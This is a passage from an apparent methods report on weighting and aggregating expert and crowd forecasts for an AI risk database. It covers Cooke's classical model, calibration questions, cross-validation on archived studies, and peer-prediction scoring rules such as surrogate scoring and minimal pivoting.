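The proof also assumes that contributors want a high score. A manipulator wants to move the estimate for a particular risk. Because answers about risks don't affect the accuracy score, the manipulator can answer the test questions honestly, get a large weight and then lie about the risk. Mixing test and risk questions in random order would help if contributors could not tell them apart, but a question about next quarter looks very different from one about a catastrophe within five years.

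### Averaging distributions or percentiles

Many people combine experts' answers by separately averaging the 5th percentiles, the medians and the 95th percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows how this can go wrong with an example in which one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the distributions instead gives a 90 percent range from just above 0 to just below 11, with nearly half of the probability close to each end.

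Cooke (2022) explains the difference in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. When analysts average percentiles, the width of the result is the average of the experts' widths, no matter how far apart their estimates are. The variance of an averaged distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the distribution. If the two experts' distributions are normal, the standard deviation is about 5 for the averaged distribution and 0.3 for the averaged percentiles.

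Across 49 studies, Cooke found that averaging experts' percentiles failed the accuracy test at the 5 percent level in 28, while averaging their distributions with equal weights failed in only two. Averaging medians can also produce large errors. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200.

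Averaging percentiles also has advantages. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* points out that it gives the same mean as averaging distributions, always gives a sharper forecast, and can sometimes give a better one. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that averaged distributions can be too wide. This is likely when experts broadly agree and each already gives a suitably wide range. But contributors to an AI risk database often disagree about how the world works, and the published range should show that disagreement, so averaging distributions is the safer choice. The ransomware simulation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in effect did this by using one randomly chosen expert's distributions in each run.

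Percentile averaging suits interpolation. If a database has distributions for the number of incidents in 2028 and 2030 and needs one for 2029, averaging the percentiles gives a range of intermediate width. Averaging the distributions could give a range wider than either year's.

### Calibration questions for AI risks

Existing AI risk studies offer few tests to copy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's open questions. In the ransomware study, the researchers checked whether experts far from the group's consensus also gave wide ranges, but this compares experts with one another rather than with the truth.

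Hanea and Nane say the best calibration questions are about the same subject as the questions of interest and have answers that nobody knows yet, such as a figure in an official report due next month. They treat past facts from a related subject as a last resort. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a typical study. They also recommend using the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one task may not carry over to another.

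Counts of recorded incidents are closest to the subject of a risk database. For example, a test question could be how many cases of AI-assisted fraud the AI Incident Database will add next quarter. The answer is a number that will be known within months. But the count also depends on news coverage, the editors' workload and their rules for accepting reports. A contributor could score well by understanding the incident database without understanding the harm, or could change the answer by submitting reports.

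Percentiles don't work for small counts. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert estimates how many of ten reefs will become diseased and gives a median of one. The only lower whole number is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero would imply a 5 percent chance of a negative number. Operators would therefore need broad categories that collect dozens of incidents per quarter.

Benchmark results are plentiful and easy to check. A question might ask for the highest score any AI system will reach on a named test of hacking skills by a certain date. But capability is only one part of risk, and once scores approach 100 percent, contributors have little room to give three different percentiles. Staff at AI companies may also know unreleased results, which would raise their weight on questions about harm to society, where they may have no such advantage.

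Questions about dated policy events test whether contributors understand governments, whose actions affect whether a dangerous capability leads to harm. Official records usually settle these questions clearly. Most are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill will become law by June, but operators can sometimes ask for a quantity instead, such as how many governments will adopt a certain rule. The main objections are that some officials will know the answer in advance, and that contributors who always predict delay may score well without knowing anything about AI.

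A mixture of all three is best, partly because one unexpected development can affect many answers on the same subject. Suppose all 20 questions are about benchmarks and AI improves faster than almost anyone expected. Most true answers will fall above most contributors' medians, so even sensible contributors will look badly calibrated. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated tests with linked questions and found that the standard accuracy score rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5 percent.

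Calleo's basic correction replaces N in the accuracy formula with the number of independent questions the test is worth. Suppose a contributor's intervals contain 0, 5, 10 and 5 of the 20 true answers. The accuracy is 0.006 if the questions are independent, but 0.10 if they are worth only ten independent ones. In three social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions were worth 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding similar questions has a limited effect. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions is worth no more than about 15 independent ones. Incident counts and policy events may also respond to the pace of AI progress, so a mixed test would reduce this problem but not remove it.

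### Keeping the test secure

The model assumes that experts do not know the answers, and the classical procedure uses supervision to ensure this. Hanea and Nane say that experts who take part remotely should answer questions about the past with a facilitator present, for example on a video call. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to large numbers of people, and collecting estimates through an open database is close to doing that online.

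A contributor could gain a large weight by cheating. After looking up all ten answers, they could give narrow ranges around eight of them and deliberately set one range too low and one too high, producing the ideal pattern of 1, 4, 4, 1. With an informativeness of 3.8, the product of calibration and informativeness would be 0.83 × 3.8 = 3.1. If this contributor joined the careful expert from the earlier example, the careful expert's share of the weight would fall to 24 percent.

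Contributors can also use an AI model to answer the test, and the model may have past answers in its training data or find them online. *Scalable Delphi (2026)* lists several studies in which AI models replaced human panel members, including one on cyber risk. A determined contributor could also follow the advice in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs (2026)*, which recommends larger models and a correction called conformal prediction. This correction adjusts a model's ranges using its errors on at least 15 questions with known answers.

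Using an AI model isn't cheating if the same model answers both the test and the questions about risks, because the weight then reflects the accuracy of the model that produced the estimates. The weight becomes misleading when someone uses a model for the test and then submits a personal opinion about the risks. Operators can't detect this switch from the numbers alone. They also can't tell from the test whether one person or AI model is behind several accounts.

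Contributors cannot look up the answers to questions that settle after submission. Operators would close submissions before the period a question covers begins, since someone answering in the last week of a quarter could already count most of the incidents. They would also write new questions for each round. Contributors could still copy forecasts from public sites, use inside information or try to influence the outcome. The drawback is that a new contributor would wait months for a performance weight, and until then the operators would need another rule, such as a small equal share.

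Asking about unpublished data could shorten the wait. Hanea and Nane mention confidential reports on past Salmonella outbreaks as a source of questions. An AI risk database might ask about figures in a partner's report due out next week. Each set of questions would work only until the report is leaked or published.

### Risks that either happen or do not

For many entries in a risk database, contributors estimate the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe within five years. The percentile test does not apply to these estimates, because the outcome is yes or no and cannot fall into one of four intervals.

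Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, describe Cooke's alternative. Experts sort events into ten bins by probability: 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on. For bin i, let nᵢ be the number of events in it, sᵢ the share that happened and pᵢ the midpoint of the bin. The gap for that bin is:

I(sᵢ, pᵢ) = sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))

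The test adds up 2nᵢ × I(sᵢ, pᵢ) over the bins and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. As a rule of thumb, the result is reliable only if nᵢpᵢ and nᵢ(1 − pᵢ) are both at least 4 in every bin. The lowest bin has a midpoint of 5 percent, so it needs 80 events, and all ten bins together need 288. Very few volunteers would answer that many questions, and answers of 1 percent and 9 percent would still be treated as the same because both fall in the lowest bin.

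Hanea and Nane propose a score that works with fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the number the contributor's bins imply. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a contributor puts ten events in the 5 percent bin and ten in the 95 percent bin, which implies a total of ten. If all ten unlikely events happen and none of the likely ones do, the total is also ten, so the contributor gets a perfect score despite being wrong about every event. Hanea and Nane also found unstable results in real forecasting data, and say the score needs more work.

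For yes-or-no risks, the Brier score is a better basis for weights because it compares each forecast with its own outcome, although it also needs many questions to separate skill from luck. For risks measured as a quantity, such as annual losses from AI-assisted fraud, contributors could give percentiles and the database could use the classical model. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two formats in one test, so contributors who answer both kinds of question would need two tests and two sets of weights.

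## Tests of performance weighting on archived expert studies

Performance weights are useful only if they work on questions that weren't used to set them. Analysts seldom learn the true answers to the questions they hired experts for, but they know the answers to the calibration questions from dozens of past studies. Researchers can therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of those calibration questions and testing them on the rest.

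### Results from 49 studies

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, re-analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. They first used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result, multiplying accuracy by informativeness as the classical model does. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. This comparison is too generous to performance weighting, because the weights favour experts who happened to do well on those questions.

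A fairer test set the weights on 80 percent of a study's questions and scored both methods on the other 20 percent. A study with ten questions allows 45 choices of eight, so the test averaged the scores from 45 runs. Performance weighting now did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and its typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.44.

Cooke and colleagues later extended this test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting scored higher in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries. The geometric mean of the score ratios was 1.63. Unless the results for the first 33 studies changed, performance weighting scored higher in all 16 added studies.

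The gain came from narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting roughly doubled informativeness, which corresponds to a 90 percent range about half as wide. Accuracy fell slightly, averaging 0.43 in the 49 studies with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5.

However, this test detects overconfidence poorly. In a study with ten questions, each round tests the combined estimate on only two. If the estimate's 90 percent ranges contained only 60 percent of true answers, they would still contain both answers 36 percent of the time. Averaging over 45 rounds helps less than it seems, because all the rounds reuse the same ten questions.

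The advantage also depends on how many questions set the weights, as Colson and Cooke's results for the 33 studies show:

| Share of questions used to set the weights | Typical score ratio | Studies in which performance weighting won |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 22 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 22 |
| 70% | 1.38 | 26 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 26 |
| 90% | 1.53 | 25 |

Most of the studies had about ten questions, so the 30 percent row represents roughly three questions. Performance weighting's 20 wins in 33 studies could easily be due to chance. Colson and Cooke preferred the 80 percent split because the weights had mostly stopped fluctuating at that point. Their conclusion doesn't depend on that choice, since performance weighting still won in 23 studies when they averaged over all the splits.

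Performance weighting helped most when a panel included a very good expert. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was lower. The numbers of experts and questions mattered less.

Performance weighting can also fail in ways that show up only on questions held back from setting the weights. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, it scored 0.61 against 0.36 for equal weighting when the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. On held-back questions, it scored less than half as well as equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might choose equal weights in such a case, but analysts would have to test the weights on held-back questions to identify one.

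Many users of a risk database want a single number instead of a distribution. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to get one. The plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted one. By these figures, performance weighting cut the error by only about 12 percent compared with equal weighting. Most of the improvement over the plain average came from asking experts for ranges and combining them into a distribution, which requires no test questions. Even the 12 percent may be too high, because the study measured the errors on the same questions it used to set the weights.

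### Skill or noise

About three quarters of the 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the 5 percent level. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that the best and worst accuracy scores in a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that most panels had one or two experts who passed.

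Such gaps look like differences in skill, but a test of ten questions leaves a lot to luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, examine what they call the random expert hypothesis, which holds that experts on a panel differ only by chance. The test works by shuffling answers:

1. Take all the experts' answers to one question and deal them out at random, one to each member of an imaginary panel.
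2. Do the same for every other question, so that each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of real people's answers.
3. Calculate the imaginary experts' scores.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see where the real panel's scores fall among the shuffled ones.

If experts differ only by chance, the real panel should look like any of the shuffled ones. If one expert is consistently good and the others bad, shuffling gives everyone some bad answers, and the good expert's high score disappears. The equally weighted combination stays the same because it uses every answer to a question no matter who gave it.

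Cooke and colleagues found that the real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95 percent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies. About 2.5 such studies would be expected by chance. This is strong evidence that many panels contain real differences in skill, at least on the calibration questions.

They also estimate that noise alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. They calculated the share of shuffled panels that did better than the real one in each study, then added up these shares to get 10.6. But the share averages one half, not one, where noise is the whole explanation, so a total of 10.6 would be consistent with as many as 21 such panels, or about 43 percent.

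The very low scores were harder to reproduce by shuffling than the very high ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for reliably bad experts than for reliably outstanding ones, which favours using a test to remove poor performers over using it to select the best one. Consistently low scores also don't show whether an expert lacked skill, misunderstood percentiles or was tired all day.

### Weights that swing between 0 and 1

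Even where skill differs, the weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for setting the weights. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 1, so the choice of questions could determine whether one person supplied the whole estimate or none of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights.

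An expert's weight can depend heavily on a single question even when the experts answer many. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a study of atmospheric dispersion with eight experts and 23 questions. When one question was left out, the leading expert's weight ranged from 41 to 100 percent, depending on the question.

If an open database added test questions every quarter, a published estimate could jump even though no contributor had changed their mind. Part of this instability comes from the optimised cutoff. Operators could drop the cutoff or shrink the weights toward equality, but they would probably lose some of the gain. Colson and Cooke found that optimising the cutoff contributed significantly to the model's scores, at least on the questions used to set the weights.

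### The dispute over equal weights

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, describe the simple average as the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts, and its defenders have challenged Cooke's classical model for years. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the model on questions that were not used to set the weights, by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights on the others and scoring the prediction for the missing one. Performance weighting beat the simple average in 9 of 14 studies, a result at least that good being likely by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance weighting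 and the simple average.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against performance weighting, and gave an example with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80 percent, and another says 20. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half of the weight and the combined estimate is 50 percent. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining five heads and four tails make the first expert look four times as credible, and the combined estimate for heads rises to 68 percent, which leaves 32 percent for the omitted tail. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so the combined estimate always gives the omitted result too little probability.

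The objection is sound, and it applies in a weaker form when researchers hold back 20 percent of the questions. Performance weighting therefore did better in its 42 studies despite some bias against it. On the other hand, Cooke devised the model and co-wrote both re-analyses. The data are public, so others can check the results, but checking them takes care. Colson and Cooke found that separately written programs had produced inconsistent results, and they corrected some errors in the program they used.

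The journal *Risk Analysis* published a broader debate in 2015. According to Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Bolger and Rowe argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. Cooke objected in a reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had not used the public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

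According to Cooke and colleagues, *Averaging probability forecasts* (Winkler, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2018) also raised the concern that noise could outweigh any differences in skill. The shuffling test addresses much of this concern, but only for calibration questions.

The two sides also value different things in a forecast. Hanea and colleagues quote an opponent of the classical model who wrote that "in most cases, informativeness is more important than calibration". Hanea and colleagues disagree because overconfident estimates can lead to dangerous decisions.

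Cooke gives an example of two people who forecast rain for the same number of days and use each probability from 5 to 95 percent equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains every time the forecast is above 50 percent and never when it is below. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke regards this as a reason not to use the Brier score for testing experts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would still prefer the second forecaster. The choice is harder for rare catastrophes, because a user may need to know whether events given a 2 percent probability happen about 2 percent of the time.

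Neither the archive nor the shuffling test shows that skill on calibration questions carries over to the questions of interest. Cross-validation uses performance on some calibration questions to predict performance on others, and the answers to all of them can usually be found within months. A contributor may be good at predicting next quarter's incident count but bad at judging the chance of a catastrophe. A direct test would need questions of interest whose answers later become known, and Cooke reports that only a few studies have had them.

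### Adding performance weights to the IDEA protocol

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tested performance weights on something closer to an open crowd, 58 volunteers who answered by email. They worked in eight groups and followed the IDEA protocol, as the experts in the ransomware study did. The 13 questions concerned future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find.

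Only 23 of the 58 experts passed the accuracy test at the 5 percent level. Across the eight groups, the median combined score, which is accuracy multiplied by informativeness, was 0.41 with equal weights and between 0.50 and 0.60 with optimised performance weights. Accuracy did not improve, so the gain came entirely from informativeness. In some groups, the optimised weights produced best estimates further from the truth than those of the group's median member.

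Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that performance weighting does not guarantee one. They set and tested the weights on the same 13 questions. In Colson and Cooke's archive, much larger gains measured this way shrank by more than half on held-back questions, so a gain this small might disappear altogether.

The handling of zeros affected accuracy more than the choice of weights did. The classical model needs a participant's three percentile estimates to differ, but some participants had given zero as both their lowest and their best estimate, so the researchers replaced these zeros with tiny positive numbers. A true answer of zero then fell below the participant's range and counted as a miss. When the researchers corrected this on two questions, the median accuracy of equal weighting and of every kind of performance weighting rose from 0.36 or less to above 0.53.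 This is another reason for a risk database to avoid test questions about small counts.

The study also gives operators a reason not to rely on credentials instead of tests. Some individuals beat their group's combined estimate, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones would.

### Forecasting tournaments and longer histories

In a forecasting tournament, contributors do build up track records. Hanea and colleagues used the IDEA protocol in a tournament that US intelligence began funding in 2011, with 150 participants and 155 yes-or-no questions about world events. In the later years, they put the best performers from the previous year into one group without telling them. This group had a better Brier score than the others each year, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, weighting the top group's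 members by performance improved its score slightly more, but again not significantly. Because each group had only about ten people, this is weak evidence that past performance helps predict future performance.

The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, selected from a pool of more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke point out that choosing superforecasters amounts to giving about 98 percent of participants a weight of zero. Selection this strict requires a large crowd and a long record.

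Budescu and Chen's contribution weights use a track record in another way. For each settled question, the organisers calculate the group's score with and without a given person. People who improve the group's score on average share the weight in proportion to their contribution, and the rest get none. Suppose four accounts rely on the same source, a fifth works alone, and neither of two events happens:

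| | Event A | Event B | Average Brier score | Group's score if one such account leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 10% | 50% | 0.130 | 0.105 |
| The fifth | 50% | 15% | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Average of all five | 18% | 43% | 0.109 | |

Lower scores are better, so the fifth account is the least accurate. It is also the only one whose removal would worsen the group's score, because it was right where the others were wrong. Contribution weighting has the advantage of giving it credit for this, while weights based only on each person's own accuracy would favour the other four. But after just two questions, contribution weighting would give the fifth account all of the weight, and the group's score would worsen from 0.109 to 0.136. Contribution weights therefore need a longer record too.

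How long depends on the differences that the organisers hope to detect. Cooke simulated tests with percentile questions and offers rules of thumb:

| Type of expert | Questions needed to tell them from good experts |
|---|---|
| 90 percent ranges catch 40 percent of true answers, and most answers are too high | About 10 |
| 90 percent ranges catch 60 percent of true answers | About 20 |
| 90 percent ranges catch 80 percent of true answers | More than 50 |

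With ten questions, a 60 percent expert still has a 14 percent chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated one. Yes-or-no questions usually provide less information per answer, so it is not surprising that the Good Judgment Project needed 100 or more. A short percentile test can detect gross overconfidence but cannot rank good contributors.

### From small panels to anonymous crowds

The panels in the 2019 version of the archive had 4 to 21 experts. Organisers had checked their credentials, and analysts usually questioned them in interviews or supervised meetings. The finding that most experts are overconfident probably also applies to an open database, since unvetted contributors are unlikely to be better calibrated than professionals. Skill probably varies at least as much among these contributors as among the experts, and performance weighting can help more when skill varies more.

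The success of the weights themselves is less likely to carry over, because more people will score well by luck in a large crowd. Suppose 1,000 people take a ten-question test. 100 of them are perfectly calibrated, and the other 900 give 90 percent ranges that contain the true answer only 60 percent of the time. About 3 of the calibrated people will get the highest possible accuracy score, but so will about 15 of the overconfident ones. The overconfident people also tend to give narrower ranges, so the model will give them more weight for informativeness. A rule that gives most of the weight to the top scorers would therefore base the estimate largely on people who were lucky.

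Requiring a pass at the 5 percent level would not solve this, because about 46 percent of the overconfident people would pass. Doubling the test to 20 questions would help far more. About 3 of the calibrated people would still get the top score, but on average fewer than one of the 900 others would. A panel of ten experts can use a short test because it has few people who could score well by luck. An open database would need a longer test, but its contributors are volunteers who may not finish it.

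Supervision is also hard to reproduce online. Hemming and colleagues mention a study in which experts discovered the source of the data behind the questions. In the tournament data, participants who commented more and shared more sources had better Brier scores. But if operators used activity as a substitute for a test, contributors could easily post more comments to gain weight, and a manipulator would have more reason than most to do so.

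## Scoring contributors against one another when no answers are known

A peer score compares a contributor's answers only with other contributors' answers, so it avoids the long test that volunteers may not finish. Accurate people respond to the same facts, so they agree with one another more often than people who guess, who agree only by chance.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, built an aggregation rule on this idea:

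1. Collect forecasts on many questions that nobody can settle yet.
2. Use all the forecasts together to calculate a peer score for each person.
3. For each question, keep the people with the best peer scores among those who answered it. The number to keep is a tenth of all forecasters or ten people, whichever is larger.
4. Average the forecasts of the people who remain.

They tried five peer scores, which performed about equally well. All five depend on the same two assumptions:

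- The questions are independent and similar, so that someone who is right 70 percent of the time on some of them is equally reliable on the rest.
- Forecasters' errors are independent given the truth, so one person's mistake does not make another person's more likely.

### Surrogate scoring

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) proposed scoring each forecast against a noisy stand-in for the truth and then correcting for the noise. In Wang and colleagues' version, the stand-in is a random "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the average of everyone else's forecasts.

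Let e₀ be the chance that z is "yes" when the event does not happen, and e₁ the chance that z is "no" when it does. A forecast of p would have a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happened and p² if it did not. Its surrogate score is:

if z is "yes": [(1 − e₀)(1 − p)² − e₁p²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

if z is "no": [(1 − e₁)p² − e₀(1 − p)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose someone forecasts 80 percent, e₀ is 0.1 and e₁ is 0.3. The surrogate score is −0.26 if z is "yes" and 0.74 if z is "no". If the event happens, z is "yes" 70 percent of the time, so the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04, which is the Brier score the forecaster would get if the operators knew the outcome. If the event does not happen, the expected score is 0.64, which also matches the Brier score for that outcome.

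The operators can estimate the error rates from how often people agree. They turn each forecast into a random "yes" or "no" in the same way and draw three people for every question. Let c₁ be how often one of them says "yes", c₂ how often two both do, and c₃ how often all three do. If a share π of the events will happen, then:

c₁ = π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀

c₂ = π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²

c₃ = π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³

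If the three frequencies are 22, 10.6 and 6.94 percent, the solution is π = 20 percent, e₀ = 10 percent and e₁ = 30 percent. These values can be estimated because two people both say "yes" 10.6 percent of the time, whereas they would do so only 0.22² = 4.8 percent of the time if their answers had nothing to do with the truth.

The same frequencies would appear if 80 percent of the events happened and everyone reversed their answers. Liu and Chen therefore need outside information on whether more than half of the events will happen. The operators of a risk database would usually know this.

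The correction works poorly when the stand-in is unreliable. In the example, the two possible scores are 1 point apart. If the error rates added up to 0.9, the scores would be 6 points apart, and the operators would need far more forecasts to average out the noise. Shared mistakes cause a worse problem, because they can make the stand-in look more reliable than it is. In one set of general-knowledge questions, the true error rates added up to 0.94, so the stand-in was almost worthless, but Liu and Chen's method estimated a total of 0.66. Common misconceptions would produce this result, because people who make the same mistake agree with one another. For a set of questions about US state capitals, the estimates matched the true rates to two decimal places.

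### Correlated agreement

Correlated agreement measures how much more often two people agree than chance would predict. Suppose two contributors answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, each says "yes" to 20, and both say "yes" to 14. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "yes" to about 4, so the excess is 10 questions, or 0.10 of the total. They both say "no" to 74 questions, compared with 64 expected by chance, which adds another 0.10. The score is the sum of the positive differences, 0.20. The operators repeat this with other peers and average the scores.

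Subtracting chance agreement matters for rare events. Two people who each say "no" at random 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of questions, but their expected agreement beyond chance is zero.

To score probabilities, Wang and colleagues treat a forecast of 30 percent as a "yes" 30 percent of the time. The score then equals twice the size of the covariance between two people's forecasts, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. On a list of unlikely harms, this can reward exaggerated forecasts. If one contributor gives some risks 2 percent and others 6 percent, and a second gives those same risks 20 and 60 percent, the second scores ten times as high against any third person, even if the smaller numbers are right. Surrogate scoring suits a risk database better because it avoids this problem by estimating the Brier score.

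Correlated agreement also gives a high score to someone who always gives the opposite of the right answer, since those answers are as closely related to the truth as correct ones. Wang and colleagues assume that forecasters do better than chance, but manipulators may not.

### Results on 14 datasets

Wang and colleagues tested their rule on 14 sets of human answers to questions with known outcomes, which the rule did not use. Four sets came from the Good Judgment Project and three from a 2018 forecasting competition run by US intelligence. The other seven came from MIT quizzes about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. They measured accuracy with a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5.

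With the five peer scores, the rule's mean Brier scores were 0.221 to 0.230, where lower is better. The plain mean of all forecasts scored 0.290. A log-odds average scored 0.317, using a version that doubles the average log odds to push the result away from 50 percent. Splitting the datasets by type changes the picture:

| Method | Seven sets of real forecasts | Seven quizzes | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
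| Plain mean | 0.169 | 0.410 | 0.290 |
| Doubled log-odds average | 0.108 | 0.526 | 0.317 |
| Peer scores, then mean | 0.115–0.123 | 0.321–0.344 | 0.221–0.230 |

The log-odds average did badly overall only because of the quizzes, which their designers had filled with questions that most people were likely to get wrong. On real forecasts, it did slightly better than the peer-score rule and did not require scoring anyone. The comparison somewhat favours the log-odds average, because researchers had developed it on Good Judgment Project data. Doubling the log odds is also risky when contributors share evidence, as they would in an open database. Still, the test supports peer scores in forecasting less strongly than the overall averages suggest.

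The plain mean beat all five versions of the peer-score rule on two datasets. In one part of the 2018 competition, the mean scored 0.184 and the five versions scored 0.187 to 0.196, where lower is better. On one set of art prices, the mean scored 0.473 and the five versions scored 0.522 to 0.536. The rule normally keeps a tenth of the contributors, but never fewer than ten, so it kept half of the 20 people who answered the art questions.

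Before the test, Wang and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than 15 forecasts. Even so, the gains were smaller in the 2018 competition, where people answered 28 to 37 questions on average, than in the Good Judgment Project, where they answered 40 to 62. Most visitors to an open database would probably submit fewer than 15 forecasts.

Peer scores identify skill to some extent. About half of the people in the top 30 percent on one peer score were in the top 30 percent on all five, and about 60 percent of that group truly belonged there, compared with the 30 percent expected from random selection. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores to set weights when forecasting whether published scientific findings would hold up. The team cautioned that without the true answers, they could not say much about whether they had found the best experts.

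### Asking what others will say

Other methods also ask each contributor to predict what other people will answer. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 percent say yes, but on average the group predicts that 80 percent will. "No" gets 35 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 20 percent, so the method selects "no", which is correct. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others get it wrong, so they predict many "yes" votes.

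McCoy and Prelec explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) that if 65 percent of people vote that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the result means little until one knows how people would have voted if it were the capital and if it were not. Contributors' predictions of one another's votes provide some of that information.

Minimal pivoting applies a similar idea to probabilities:

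combined estimate = 2 × mean of own estimates − mean of predicted estimates

If contributors' own estimates average 40 percent and they expect others' to average 50 percent, the adjusted estimate is 2 × 40 − 50 = 30 percent. The predicted average of 50 percent mostly reflects evidence that everyone has seen, while private evidence has moved contributors' own estimates 10 points lower. A plain average counts the shared evidence too heavily, so the formula doubles that movement.

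On the seven quizzes, minimal pivoting scored 0.423, slightly worse than the plain mean's 0.410 (lower is better). It did better on state capitals, where some people knew both the answer and the common mistake, but worse on skin lesions and art prices.

In a risk database, minimal pivoting can also produce negative estimates. If contributors' own estimates average 4 percent and they expect others' to average 10 percent, the formula gives −2 percent. It is also easier to manipulate than the plain mean. Among 100 contributors, one account can move the plain mean by at most 1 percentage point, but it can move the minimal pivoting result by 3 points by giving an extreme estimate and predicting the opposite extreme for everyone else.

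Organisers can also pay people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which is called reciprocal scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which participants paid this way were slightly less accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule, but the difference was not significant. They also worked just as long and consulted as many sources. This suggests that reciprocal scoring can motivate effort, but it does not show that the people who best predict others are right about distant risks.

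That distinction matters for extinction. The 2022 tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100:

| Accuracy in predicting others | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Bottom fifth | 7% | 32% |

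Weighting experts by this measure could therefore cut their combined estimate sharply. *The Returns to Science* suggests that people who predict others well may understand opposing arguments better. But McCoy and Prelec note that people also tend to assume others think as they do. Someone with an unusual view will then predict the group badly whether or not the view is correct, so experts with high estimates could score poorly even if they were right.

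### Estimating skill and truth together

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the true answers and each person's error rates at the same time. Models of this kind are called latent-truth models because they treat the truth as a hidden quantity. A simple version works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy from how often they match the guesses.
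3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving accurate people more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

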